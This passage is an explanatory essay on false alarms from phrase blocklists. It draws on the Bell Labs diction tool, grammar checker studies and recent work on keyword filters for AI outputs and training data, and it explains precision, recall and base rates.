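# False alarms from phrase blocklists: what the record of diction tools and grammar checkers predicts for keyword filters on AI outputs

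## What is a phrase blocklist, and what counts as a false alarm?

A phrase blocklist is a fixed list of words or phrases that a program searches for in a text. The program reports every match, whatever the surrounding sentence means. Around 1980, Bell Laboratories put such a list into the diction tool of its Writer's Workbench, a set of programs for improving technical prose. Companies now use similar lists to keep certain words out of the output of AI language models.

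The Bell Laboratories list included "the fact" to catch wordy sentences like "The launch slipped a week due to the fact that a valve froze", where "because" could replace "due to the fact that". But the entry also matches "Nobody at the inquiry disputed the fact, only its cause", which is not wordy. A program that searches for "the fact" flags both sentences. A flag is one report by a tool that a stretch of text breaks its rule. The first flag is correct, but the second is a false alarm, meaning a flag on acceptable text, which engineers usually call a false positive.

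Lists that screen AI text can raise false alarms in the same way. Suppose the company behind a medical chatbot blocks the phrase "lethal dose". The filter will stop an answer that tells someone how much of a drug would kill them, but it will also stop one that warns a parent how small the lethal dose of iron tablets is for a toddler.

### Counting right and wrong flags

A tool's false alarm rate depends on what you divide the number of false alarms by, and the possible rates are far apart. In the invented example below, an editor read 1,000 sentences and judged 100 of them bad, and a tool then checked the same sentences.

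| | Bad | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 855 | 925 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are truly bad before any filter runs, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of bad items that the tool flags, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the tool flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 30 of 75, or 40%.

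The tool wrongly flags only 5% of acceptable sentences, yet three in five of its flags are wrong. Acceptable sentences outnumber bad ones nine to one, so that 5% comes to 45 sentences, against the 30 bad sentences the tool catches. A vendor who quotes the 5% and a user who complains that most of the flags are wrong can both be right. If bad sentences were rarer, precision would be even lower at the same false alarm rate.

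Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here. The tool in the table gets 885 of 1,000 sentences right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 900. *Problems in Evaluating Grammatical Error Detection Systems*, by Chodorow, Dickinson and colleagues, describes a collection of essays by Chinese, Japanese and Russian speakers in which 13% of the prepositions were wrong, so a checker that always answered "no error" would score 87%. Precision can also mislead, because a tool that flags at random has a precision equal to the base rate and so looks twice as good on text with twice as many errors. Chodorow and colleagues advise researchers to publish the four raw counts, from which readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

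Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports figures for a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. The service returns a risk score, so it is not a blocklist, but the same arithmetic applies. Its detector for social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access) flagged 92.5% of the harmful English messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones. About half of the test messages were harmful, and on that mix 95.7% of the flags were right. On a platform where one message in a hundred is harmful, only about 18% of the flags would be right at the same two rates. The service might do better in practice, because Tuzhykov deliberately made the test difficult by having most of the harmless messages share a topic and vocabulary with the harmful ones. It also flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages in the full test.

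The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per answer. If a list flags 5% of acceptable sentences, and the flags fall independently of one another, then about 64% of acceptable twenty-sentence answers will contain at least one flag. A grammar checker's rate per sentence is therefore comparable with an AI filter's rate per answer only after one is converted into the other.

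Evaluators also have some freedom in choosing which acceptable items to count. In the learner's sentence "He is fond beer", an example from Chodorow and colleagues, an evaluator could count every gap where the checker inserted no preposition as a correct decision, or count none of them. In one of their worked examples, adding 100 easy non-errors raises accuracy from 54% to 77% with no change in the tool. On the same counts, the false alarm rate drops from 30% to 11%, while precision and recall don't change.

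### Where the list sits, and what a flag does

A phrase blocklist can screen the user's request to a language model, the model's output or its training data. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist*, the manual page of a small commercial product, describes a list that screens requests. The list matches substrings, so the entry "foo" also catches "foobar", and a single match rejects the whole request.

Developers also run phrase lists over training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing every document that contains two or more listed terms, or passing those documents to a classifier trained on labelled examples for a second check. The second check discards fewer acceptable documents but lets more bad ones through. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a hand-made list of terms associated with writing about misaligned AI. Its makers aimed to catch all 230 target documents in a labelled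 sample while removing less than a tenth of the training data. Ordinary technical terms such as "neural networks" were among the most common triggers, and the list also flagged documents on software, biology and military affairs. Accepting these false alarms may be reasonable for someone who wants to remove every target document, but it would be strange in a tool that interrupts a reader.

An output filter checks what the model has written before the reader sees it. Of the three arrangements, this is the most like a writing tool, since both look for phrases in finished prose. Amazon and Microsoft offer output filters to developers who build on their cloud services. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that accepts up to 10,000 custom entries of up to three words each, matches them exactly, and can be switched on separately for requests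 and answers. Microsoft also has separate lists for prompts and replies, and accepts search patterns as well as exact phrases.

Phrase-matching tools differ more in what they do after a match than in how they match. The diction tool was advisory, meaning that it printed its flags and left the rest to the writer. A blocking filter withholds, cuts or replaces the flagged text without asking the reader. Microsoft's filter, for example, cuts off the answer where the listed phrase appears. The same list can be used to block text or only to report it. AWS offers one setting that replaces the text with a fixed message and another that only reports the detection. The reporting setting still differs from an advisory tool, because the report goes to the developer's software and the person reading the answer may never learn of it.

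A false alarm from an advisory tool takes the writer a few seconds to dismiss, at least while flags are few. If a blocking filter raises one, the reader loses some or all of the answer, including the text needed to check whether the flag was right. When a list wrongly removes a document from training data, probably nobody notices that the particular document is missing.

Advisory tools also have an acceptance rate, the share of flags on which the writer makes the suggested change. Developers can log it easily, but it can differ from precision because a hurried writer may take bad advice to be safe and a stubborn one may turn down good advice. In an abstract collected in CALICO's *Abstracts AALL09* (2009), Claudia Leacock, Michael Gamon and Chris Brockett describe logs of the suggestions that thousands of users accepted from ESL Assistant, a Microsoft Research proofreading prototype for learners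 of English. They concluded that users could tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. If so, the acceptance rate is informative about precision, though the two may differ unless users accept every correct suggestion and reject every incorrect one. A blocking filter has no acceptance rate because users can't reject its decisions.

### Acceptable by whose standard?

To use any of these measures, somebody must first sort the items into bad and acceptable. The editor in the invented example did this easily, but real judges have a lot of trouble with it, even on small questions.

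Tetreault and Chodorow (2008), in *Native Judgments of Non-Native Usage*, trained two native speakers of English to mark wrong prepositions in learners' essays. Both had done similar work before and practised on 2,000 examples. On 1,336 prepositions they both judged, they agreed 95% of the time on whether and how the preposition was wrong. The first rater called 86 prepositions wrong and the second called 97, but they both rejected only 60 of the 123 that at least one of them called wrong. The overall agreement was high because both raters found the other 1,213 prepositions fine. On a separate set of 2,000 prepositions, the same checker's measured precision differed by 10%, and its recall by 5%, depending on which rater's judgments the researchers used.

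Mistakes matter more when the filter targets harmful content, and the standard for judging them is vaguer. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four training-data filters and three guardrails (models that check requests and answers) on 500 web sentences, and had two linguistics students review the same sentences. One of the filters removes any text containing a term from a list of sexual vocabulary, "with no attention to context". The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

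It would be a mistake to read those figures as precision and conclude that only about one flag in ten was right.

The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are presumably harder than average. They had also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, which is a different question from whether the text is toxic. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Their reasons sometimes conflicted on similar material. For example, they wanted some advertisements for sex work removed as demeaning, and others kept because removal would make sex workers invisible.

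Part of the trouble is that "unsafe" covers several rules. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separate three of them: rules against offensive wording, hostile intent, and usable instructions for doing harm. A calmly worded recipe for poison breaks the rule on instructions without using an offensive word, while a stream of severe swearing at a broken printer breaks only the rule on wording. A blocklist responds only to wording, so the same flags may look fairly precise to someone judging wording but poor to someone judging intent. Zhang and colleagues found that language models also raise false alarms, often flagging mild, joking or quoted language under the wording rule, which expressly excluded most such cases.

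Developers sometimes make a filter stricter on purpose. In *EGS*, Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a safety system they built for school pupils, which starts with a list of about 20,000 harmful keywords and adds learned classifiers. On XSTest, a public benchmark that sets safe prompts beside similar unsafe ones, the system scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a general-purpose rival scored 0.951. Fei and colleagues attribute the gap to their stricter standard. The benchmark treats certain questions on mature or historical themes as safe, but their system intercepts them because its users are children. That may well be right, although ordinary mistakes could also produce a lower score.

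Findings about writing tools that follow from string matching itself should also hold for AI output filters, because the matching works the same way whether the listed phrase is "the fact" or "lethal dose". A rate measured on technical papers around 1980 is much less likely to hold, since it depends on the list, on how much of the text was bad and on who did the judging. It is harder to say whether what writers did about false alarms applies to filters, because writers could read the flag and overrule it, and a reader whose AI output is blocked can usually do neither.

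## How did the Writer's Workbench diction tool work, and how often did writers reject its flags?

William Vesterman of Rutgers University suggested the diction tool, and Lorinda Cherry, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, wrote it. *Writing Tools*, their paper dated November 1980, describes it as one of three programs. STYLE worked out every word's part of speech and measured features such as sentence length and the share of passive verbs. DICTION searched for about 450 phrases, with no grammatical analysis, and printed the sentences that contained them. A writer could then type a flagged phrase into EXPLAIN, an interactive thesaurus, which would suggest "use" for "utilize", for example.

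### How the program found its phrases

DICTION first removed the typesetting commands embedded in the text. It then changed capitals to lower case and replaced punctuation with blanks, so that "In fact," at the start of a sentence and "in fact" in the middle of one became the same string. Finally, it searched for every phrase on its list at once, using an extended version of fgrep, a Unix program that finds fixed strings.

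Fgrep merges the listed strings into a single network of states before it starts, and each character of the text moves it from one state to the next. It therefore reads the text only once, and searching for 450 phrases takes no more steps than searching for ten. Adding a phrase took very little extra computing time, and the main drawback was the acceptable text it would flag.

Ordinary fgrep prints each line that contains a match but doesn't show which string matched. Cherry made DICTION print whole sentences with square brackets around every match. The program could mistake the full stop in an abbreviation for the end of a sentence, but this mattered little because the writer only needed to see the phrase in context.

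For example, given the invented sentence "We utilize a second pump in order to cool the tank", the program prints "we [utilize] a second pump [in order to] cool the tank" because both bracketed phrases are on its list. Both flags are right, since "use" could replace "utilize" and "to" could replace "in order to".

A search for the bare string "the" would also find "there", "other" and "therefore", so Cherry and Vesterman advised users to put a blank before and after each entry. But when two listed phrases are adjacent, they share one blank. The first match uses it up, and the program misses the second phrase. For example, the list contains both "due to" and "the fact". If both entries have their blanks, the program will bracket only "due to" in "due to the fact that", but the writer loses little because the sentence still gets a flag.

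The entry "the fact" matches many wordy phrases. Cherry and Vesterman give eight, including "despite the fact that" (although) and "in view of the fact that" (since), and the entry also catches variants they didn't list, such as "owing to the fact that". They considered it "sufficient to point out the wordiness to the user". However, the entry also raises a false alarm on every harmless use of "the fact".

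Later editors of the list shortened more entries in this way. *Default DICTION Patterns*, the list printed with the paper, contains "perform a measurement", "carry out experiments" and "ultimate end". In a later pattern file from BSD, the University of California's version of Unix, these entries are just "perform", "carry out" and "ultimate", so the later file flags the sentence "The quartet will perform on Friday" and the printed list does not. The later file also adds single words that are often the right choice, such as "approximately" and "reveal".

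### Exceptions for "which"

Many style guides recommend "that" over "which" in a clause that identifies the thing meant, as in "the pump that failed". Cherry and Vesterman wanted to catch incorrect uses of "which", but an entry for the word alone would also flag every correct use. They therefore added exception patterns, entries beginning with "~" that the program matches like any other entry but doesn't report.

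This works because the program always takes the longest entry that fits. In "the tank in which the pump sat", both "which" and "~ in which" fit, so the program takes the second and prints nothing. Another exception is two blanks followed by "which". The program has already replaced each comma with a blank, and a comma normally has a blank after it, so the double blank shows where a comma was.

Here are five invented sentences, checked by hand against the printed list.

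| Sentence | Entry that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pump which failed was new. | "which" | Correct flag |
| The pump, which failed on Monday, was new. | Exception for a comma before "which" | No flag |
| The tank in which the pump sat was new. | Exception for "in which" | No flag |
| The hour during which the pump ran was the coldest of the night. | "which" | False alarm |
| Nobody knew which pump had failed. | "which" | False alarm |

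The fourth sentence is correct, and "that" could not replace "which" in it. The program flags it only because the list has no exception for "during which", and somebody could easily add one. The fifth sentence is harder, because an exception for "knew which" would not cover "asked which", "decide which" or "no matter which". Whoever maintains the list has to think of the good contexts one at a time, and there are a great many.

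The later BSD file suggests that its editors added exceptions as they came across false alarms. The original printed list includes "not un" to catch double negatives like "not unlikely", but because the entry matches the beginning of a longer word, it also catches "not until" and "not under". Only the BSD file exempts those two phrases. The entry "wise" matches the end of a word to catch coinages like "budgetwise". The printed list exempts "likewise", "otherwise" and "clockwise", and the BSD file adds "unwise" and the word "wise" itself. Neither exempts "lengthwise" or the standard mathematical term "pairwise".

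### "Terminate" and the personal list

Some flags are right only for certain writers, and no exception pattern can account for that, so DICTION let users supply their own pattern file. The program loaded this file after the default list, so users could suppress entries they disagreed with or add phrases they disliked. Berkeley's *diction* manual page also documents an option that drops the default list.

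Nina MacDonald, who worked on the Writer's Workbench at Bell Laboratories, gives the example of "terminate" in *The UNIX Writer's Workbench Software* (1983). The tool flagged the word, and "end", "stop" or "finish" is usually a good replacement. But "terminate" is the proper word for what happens when a computer program ends, so people who write about software often need it. They could add it to a personal dictionary, and the program would stop searching for it.

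A personal dictionary is less precise than an exception pattern. The exception for "in which" prevents false alarms in one context for every user. Suppressing "terminate" in a personal dictionary removes every flag on the word for that user, including the correct one in "The meeting will terminate at noon." This is probably a good tradeoff for someone writing a software manual. If the manual uses "terminate" 40 times and one of those uses is pompous, the writer avoids 39 false alarms and misses one correct flag.

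The designers also tried to make personal lists easy to keep. Many of the Workbench programs automatically used the user's file if it existed, so the writer didn't have to name it on every run. Commands for adding words saved users from editing the file and keeping it in order themselves. Once a user had suppressed a word, false alarms on it did not come back.

By the time MacDonald wrote, the diction program suggested replacements for the phrases it flagged, and its list had gained some phrases that might reflect sexual bias. Its matching had the same limitations as before. The program replaced quotation marks with blanks, so it could not distinguish a title or a quotation from the writer's own sentence. In MacDonald's sample run, it flagged "basic fundamentals" in a report title that the sample letter gave in quotation marks. That flag is useful only if the writer can still change the title.

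### The version people can still run

The original commands later disappeared from many Unix systems because vendors had unbundled them, according to GNU's *README*, which introduces a free replacement that Michael Haardt wrote for GNU. The replacement keeps most of the old design. According to ManKier's *diction*, a copy of the current manual page, the program still puts brackets around each match and uses a blank at the start of an entry to match whole words. Users can still add their own file or drop the default list. An exclamation mark now marks exceptions. The new version can also suggest better wording and report doubled words, and it has an option for common beginners' mistakes.

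The Linux distribution Debian still carries the program, with an English list that suggests "end" for "terminate". The BSD file listed "from which", "not until" and "rather than" as exceptions. Debian's copy of the GNU list includes them without the exclamation mark that marks an exception, so the program treats them as bad phrases and raises false alarms. Somebody probably forgot the marks when copying the entries.

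The GNU list also has entries for very common words, including "can", "its", "only" and "than". The entry for "than" is a reminder to check for missing words. Usually none are missing, so almost every such flag would be a false alarm. The reminder may still help people learning to write, which is presumably why the program has a separate option for beginners.

### The first few weeks of use

In the first few weeks after Cherry and Vesterman released DICTION, writers ran about 35,000 sentences through it and got about 5,000 matches, or one for every seven sentences. Cherry and Vesterman report that writers "seem to make the suggested changes about 50-75% of the time". At that rate, writers rejected about 1,250 to 2,500 of the matches.

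Cherry and Vesterman tested STYLE on 20 technical documents that averaged 164 sentences. At one flag per seven sentences, a document of that length would get about 23 flags, and its writer would reject between 6 and 12 of them.

If writers were always right about the flags, these figures would give DICTION a precision of 50–75% and a false alarm rate of roughly 4–8% of acceptable sentences (1,250 of 31,250 at the low end and 2,500 of 32,500 at the high end). This calculation assumes that no sentence had more than one match and that the list missed no bad sentences. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Sentences with several matches would make the real rate lower, and missed bad sentences would make it slightly higher.

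Almost 200 of the 450 phrases turned up at least once in the 35,000 sentences, averaging about 25 matches each. The rest, more than half the list, produced no flags. The paper gives no counts for individual phrases, but they must have varied widely, because "which" and "very" are far more common in technical prose than "collaborate together". A few common entries may well have produced most of the rejected flags. If so, the overall precision depended mainly on those entries.

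Cherry and Vesterman acknowledged that most of the phrases are correct in some contexts. They took the rate of changes as a sign that writers used the phrases much more often than concise writing calls for. That seems fair, since writers agreed with at least half of the flags. But in a quarter to a half of cases, writers saw the flag and left the sentence unchanged.

### Why the change rate is a rough guide to precision

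The 50–75% figure looks more like an impression than a measurement. Cherry and Vesterman write that writers "seem to" make the changes, and they don't explain where the range comes from. DICTION printed its flags and the writer edited the text separately, so the program had no record of which flags led to changes. MacDonald's group was still designing a version in which the user would accept or ignore each correction on the screen.

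They tested STYLE much more carefully. They checked its output on all 3,287 sentences of the 20 test documents, found that it had identified the sentence type (simple, compound and so on) correctly 86.5% of the time, and published a table of which types it confused with which. The paper reports no such check for DICTION. Nobody sorted its flags into right and wrong independently of the writers, or searched the text for wordy sentences that the list had missed, so its recall is unknown.

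Writers could also be wrong about the flags, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how accurate the tool was. Suppose writers changed 3,000 of the 5,000 flagged phrases, an acceptance rate of 60%. That could happen if 80% of the flags were right and writers acted on three-quarters of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. It could also happen if only 40% of the flags were right and writers acted on 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones.

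Repeated runs could also distort the count. A writer might get 20 flags on a draft, make 12 changes and run the program again, which would bring up the 8 rejected flags a second time. The program would then have reported 28 matches for 12 changes, an apparent acceptance rate of 43%, although the writer agreed with 60% of the flags. If many of the early users did this, and if Cherry and Vesterman counted every run, writers rejected fewer distinct flags than the totals suggest.

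The rate might also not have lasted beyond those few weeks. Suppose a writer's papers usually get 23 flags, of which 12 are right. After a month of corrections, the writer has learned to avoid most of the wordy phrases, and only 4 of the 12 correct flags remain. The 11 false alarms are still there, because the writer had no reason to change those sentences. Precision has dropped from 52% to 27% with no change in the list, so a tool could score worse on this measure because it teaches its users well. P. S. Gingrich's field study, published in the same 1983 journal issue as MacDonald's paper, followed the programs' reception for longer.

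Cherry might not have minded the rejected flags much. In an interview that Silverman quotes in *Text Processing and the Writer's Workbench*, Cherry said that much of the tools' value in education came from showing people who are learning to write "that they have choices". Learners tend to think of a sentence as finished once it is on paper, and the flags made them edit. On this view, a writer who considers "the fact" and decides to keep it still benefits from the program. This is easier to accept when a paper has 6 to 12 such flags than when it has a hundred.

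## How often did later grammar checkers flag correct sentences?

The grammar checkers sold for personal computers in the early 1980s worked much like the diction tool. Each searched for suspect strings listed in a table and suggested the listed correction, such as "isn't" for "isnt". Dale's 2016 review of the industry traces this method from the Writer's Workbench to commercial programs such as RightWriter and Grammatik. Developers later added parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, then statistical models of ordinary usage, and most recently language models. Each change removed some false alarms and introduced new ones.

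### How each method goes wrong

Some early programs flagged every "there", because people often write it when they mean "their". Gaynor's master's thesis, *Computer Grammar Checkers and ESL Writers* (1994), describes how Hull and others tried matching classes of words instead. One of their patterns was "to" followed by a past participle, which caught "We had to cooked everything ourselves". It also flagged a correct sentence about Arnold Schwarzenegger being "able to become Mr. Olympia", because "become" is both a past participle and the form that belongs after "to". It missed "I want to really looked", where an adverb comes in between. Hull and others could have added a pattern for the adverb, but they realised that they would never finish adding patterns and decided to build a parser.

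*The EPISTLE text-critiquing system* (Heidorn, Jensen and colleagues) describes a program IBM was developing to check business letters. It parsed each sentence with a computerised English grammar. Members of that team later built the grammar checker in Microsoft Word. A parser can connect a verb with a subject several words away, so it can flag "The list of parts are missing" without flagging "The parts on the list are missing". No phrase list of reasonable length could do this.

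When a parser misparses a sentence, it reports an error that isn't there. Yu and Davies (1997), in *Do grammar checkers work?*, collected examples from Grammatik 5, which by then had its own parser. In "How much cholesterol do I need?" the program parsed "cholesterol" as the subject of "do" and suggested a singular verb. In "two key factors" it parsed "key" as a noun and suggested a plural. In "an even more far-reaching development" it parsed "even" as an adjective, as in "an even number". A writer can suppress flags on a word like "terminate", but the only way to stop the flag on "cholesterol" is to turn off the subject-verb agreement rule, which also catches real errors.

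Parsers were also little help with articles and prepositions, where the right choice often depends on meaning. Les Perelman, a longstanding critic of computer-marked essays, gives the pair "Elizabeth saw a lamb" and "Elizabeth won't eat lamb because she is a vegetarian" in *Grammar Checkers Do Not Work* (2016). "Lamb" needs an article when it means the animal but not when it means the meat. A statistical checker learns from a huge collection of standard English how likely each construction is, and flags the unlikely ones. It can learn that "eat lamb" is normal, but its false alarms tend to fall on wording that is correct but unusual. For instance, it might flag the correct phrase "a keen knowledge of fine wines" because "knowledge" usually appears without "a".

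Other false alarms come from rules against grammatical constructions that style guides discourage. With its passive-voice rule switched on, Word flagged Perelman's sentence "The car was parked by the side of the road" and suggested "The side of the road parked the car". "By" can introduce either the person who did something or the place where it happened, and Word mistook the place for the person. A better parser would avoid that suggestion, but the flag would still be a false alarm because the writer wants to say where the car is, and it doesn't matter who parked it.

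Words with two senses have caused trouble for every kind of checker. *Grammarly's Place in the Writing Process* (Valerioti, 2022), a handout from Liberty University's writing centre, gives two examples from Grammarly, a popular online checker. Grammarly confused "brake" with "break" in a sentence about racing games, and it suggested replacing "plug in" with the noun "plugin" in "I prefer headphones that plug in".

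### Four packages and 492 correct sentences

To find a false alarm rate, a tester needs a set of sentences known to be correct, and few testers besides Gaynor have made one. He wrote 646 sentences containing 709 errors, choosing errors that learners of English often make and that the programs' makers said they could find. He then wrote the correct versions, which came to 492 because several faulty sentences often shared one. He ran both sets through four packages, two of which, Word 6.0 and Correct Grammar, used the same underlying checker.

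| Program | Errors correctly diagnosed (of 709) | Correct sentences flagged (of 492) | Precision if 1 sentence in 10 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Word 6.0 | 299 (42%) | 25 (5%) | 48% |
| Correct Grammar | 298 (42%) | 24 (5%) | 49% |
| Grammatik 5 | 349 (49%) | 37 (8%) | 42% |
| RightWriter 6.0 | 180 (25%) | 61 (12%) | 19% |

The third column gives actual false alarm rates, which look low. Most flags on Gaynor's test were also right. Word made 299 correct diagnoses and 25 false alarms, a precision of 92% excluding the 36 errors it flagged but misdiagnosed. But the test had more errors than correct sentences. The last column applies the same rates to text where one sentence in ten has an error. About half of Word's flags would be wrong in such text, as would about four in five of RightWriter's.

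The real rates were probably higher than the table suggests. Gaynor wanted to give the programs a good chance, so he kept his sentences simple and left out the rules on clichés, archaic words and the passive voice. He also ignored flags on words such as "affect" that a program flagged every time, right or wrong, unless the sentence was meant to test that word. He therefore excluded the rules most like a phrase blocklist, and his rates of 5% to 12% mostly measure the checkers' other rules.

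Gaynor also tried the programs on a real essay by an advanced learner, which had 206 errors in 73 sentences. Word correctly diagnosed 44 of the errors (21%) and raised only 6 false alarms. With nearly three errors per sentence, the essay had little correct text to flag.

### Seventeen student essays

Yu and Davies worked with 17 students in London, who ran their own essays and assignments through Grammatik 5. The program commented on 1,394 words and phrases in 17,213 words of text, or about 82 per essay. If sentences averaged 20 words, it flagged text about eleven times as often as the diction tool, though it also checked spelling, grammar and punctuation.

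Of the 376 words that Grammatik reported as misspelt, at least 244 were correct. Most of these were apparently names, but they also included "typology", "solvents" and "decontextualise". On capital letters, punctuation and similar matters, 92 of 142 flags were right, a precision of 65%. Precision was 81% for punctuation alone and 26% for capital letters. Yu and Davies didn't count the correct sentences that the program left alone, so its false alarm rate can't be calculated from their figures.

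Grammatik's style rules raised the same kinds of false alarm as the diction tool. It flagged "feedback" as jargon and suggested "response", although "feedback" is the ordinary term in education. One student quoted a writer named Moskowitz: "throughout the ages man has been striving to become more human". The program flagged the surname as a spelling error and "ages" as a possible mistake in the possessive, and the student could properly change neither. It also flagged every "which" in all 17 pieces. More than a decade earlier, the diction tool already had exception patterns that would have prevented some of those flags.

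In two essays that Yu and Davies examined closely, the program's usefulness depended heavily on the writer. A Spanish student made changes in response to 33 of 54 messages. A native English speaker on a master's course got 38 messages and made one change, deleting a word he had typed twice. These acceptance rates don't directly measure false alarms, but the English student's flags were poor. They included two names reported as misspellings and several correct noun phrases that the program had misparsed.

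### Where the "10% of correct sentences" figure comes from

Perelman wrote that 10% of the errors reported by Criterion, an Educational Testing Service (ETS) program that comments on student essays, are false positives. This figure describes precision, because it is a share of the program's flags. Valerioti cites Perelman in a student handout for the claim that Grammarly wrongly flags grammatical sentences 10% of the time, but Perelman's paper contains no such finding.

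Perelman took the figure from a 2006 study by Han, Chodorow and Leacock, who compared Criterion's flags on articles ("a", "an" and "the") with a human annotator's. The annotator agreed with about 90% of the errors Criterion reported, and Criterion found about 40% of the errors the annotator marked. Perelman cites the study for these numbers twice, once for articles and once for Criterion "overall". The study was about articles, so the overall figure is probably a slip.

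Being wrong in 10% of flags is very different from flagging 10% of correct sentences. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences contain an error. A checker with 40% recall and 90% precision catches 40 of those and wrongly flags 4 or 5 of the 900 correct sentences, a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. If it flagged 10% of the correct sentences, the rate given in the handout, it would raise 90 false alarms.

ETS would let Perelman try the newest Criterion only if it could review what he wrote in advance and require him to remove any mention of its products. He declined and subscribed instead to WriteCheck, which used the same grammar checker. He submitted 5,000 words of Noam Chomsky's essay "The Responsibility of Intellectuals". WriteCheck flagged 62 problems, and Perelman judged that only one, a sentence fragment used for emphasis, could possibly count as an error. The others included 14 sentences that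 began with a conjunction such as "and" or "but", 8 passives, and 20 supposed problems with articles and prepositions.

Almost any checker would have low precision on an essay with almost no errors, so the number of false alarms is more informative than the precision of 1 in 62. If Chomsky's sentences averaged 25 words, WriteCheck wrongly flagged up to 30% of them. That is well above the rates in Gaynor's test, though Gaynor had left out the passive and wrote simpler sentences than Chomsky.

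Perelman also ran a 354-word paper by an advanced learner through a set of checkers that included WriteCheck, Word and Grammarly. He reports results for seven, each of which found between one and five of the paper's 12 major errors. Together they found 22 out of a possible 84 and raised only three false alarms, so at least 88% of their flags were right. Their main fault on this paper was missing errors, rather than the false alarms that were the main fault on Chomsky's essay.

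Perelman objects to the word "precision". He calls the research community's vocabulary "almost Orwellian" because an administrator who hears that a program has 90% precision may not realise that it misses most errors. He is right that the figure misleads when a vendor quotes it alone, but precision is the measure that accounts for the false positives he complains about. Recall, which he accepts as a transparent measure of accuracy, does not count them, so a checker that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall.

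His better argument is that people connected with the products did most of the research. He cites one exception, in which Dikli and Bleyle compared Criterion with two instructors on 42 papers by learners. Of Criterion's 76 flags for a missing or extra article, 31 were wrong, a precision of 59% compared with the 90% that Han and colleagues found. For the wrong choice of article, 15 of 17 flags were wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair to Criterion, because Dikli and Bleyle also counted a flag as wrong if it misnamed a real error, as when a student wrote "a long" for "along" and Criterion called it an article error. Still, that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

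The best result Perelman found came from Measurement Incorporated, which reported that its essay scorer found 52% of errors in almost 2,000 sentences with "only 1% false positives". As he reports it, the 1% could be a share of the flags or of the correct sentences. If a tool flags few sentences, false alarms on 1% of the correct sentences could be a large share of its flags.

### What the critics measured

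Grammar checkers first got their reputation from reviewers. The home computing magazine Compute! (1992) recalled that the early ones were usually professional writers who ran their own copy through a checker and mocked the results. Checkers do worst on that kind of text, for the same reason as with Chomsky. Their reviews were fair advice for other professionals, but they didn't show how well the tools would work on a student's essay.

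Haswell (2005), in *Automated Text-checkers*, lists 336 items on spelling, grammar and style checkers and their forerunners, and concludes that false flags typically make up 30% to 40% of all flags. He doesn't say how he arrived at that range, which implies a precision of 60% to 70%. The diction tool's early users rejected a quarter to a half of its flags, which suggests a similar precision. Haswell found it remarkable that researchers had reported such inaccuracy for 25 years with little effect. Bruce Wampler, who developed Grammatik and sold it to WordPerfect in 1992, said ten years later that he believed the company hadn't changed the code since.

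Most of that literature is old, and much of it covers programs nobody uses now. Haswell counted 59 items from 1984 and 1985 but only 6 from 2004 and 2005. Researchers had concentrated on stand-alone packages and paid little attention to the checkers built into word processors, although those were the ones most people had by then.

Many of the best-known results concern missed errors. In a study by Brock that Gaynor summarises, three experienced teachers found 166 errors, not counting spelling, in ten compositions by learners. Correct Grammar found 19 of them, Grammatik IV found 14 and RightWriter found 4. These counts show very poor recall, but they don't measure how often the programs flagged correct sentences.

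The main figure from a widely cited test of Grammarly also doesn't show how often it flagged correct sentences. Artak Tovmasyan and Marina Dodigovic (2021) had an English professor and three graduate students mark the errors in a collection of learners' writing, then compared their marks with Grammarly's. The website Editing Research reports that Grammarly was 66% accurate, with the human markers' results counted as 100%. It came closest to them on verb tense, at 88.6%, and found less than a quarter of the errors they marked in relative clauses and sentence fragments. The 66% is therefore closer to recall than to precision, and a program could get that score whether it flagged no correct sentences or hundreds.

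Testers choose their measures partly for convenience. A blog post, *evaluating grammar checkers* (2009), points out that precision is much easier to measure, because the tester only has to check the flags and count the wrong ones. To measure recall, someone has to find every error in the text, and the false alarm rate also requires counting the sentences without errors.

Dale tried ten products in 2016, including Grammarly, and was "universally underwhelmed". He thought their grammar checking was still somewhat behind Word's and several smaller products relied heavily on tables of strings. He gives no counts, but his opinion deserves some weight because he had followed the industry for more than a decade.

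### Why developers would rather miss errors

The developer of a statistical checker can decide how many false alarms to accept. Suppose a learner writes "in the nature", and the model calculates that "in nature" is five times as likely in that context. The program will flag the phrase if the developer has set the threshold at three times as likely, but not at ten. A higher threshold prevents false alarms but misses more errors. Criterion's figures for article errors, 90% precision and 40% recall, look like the result of a high threshold. A developer can also drop a troublesome rule, and Perelman noticed that Word had stopped flagging article errors.

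There is a good case for caution. A missed error leaves the text no worse than it was, while a false alarm takes up the writer's time and may put an error into a correct sentence. Researchers built this preference into their main score, F0.5, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

Unlike the better-known F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, F0.5 gives more weight to precision. If a checker makes C correct changes, raises A false alarms and misses M errors, then F0.5 = 1.25C / (1.25C + A + 0.25M), so one false alarm lowers the score as much as four missed errors.

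In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, correct student essays under two prompts. The first prompt was to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, and the second was to make minimal edits and not paraphrase.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 45.3% | 46.9% | 46.1 | 45.6 |
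| Make minimal edits | 56.4% | 27.6% | 37.0 | 46.7 |

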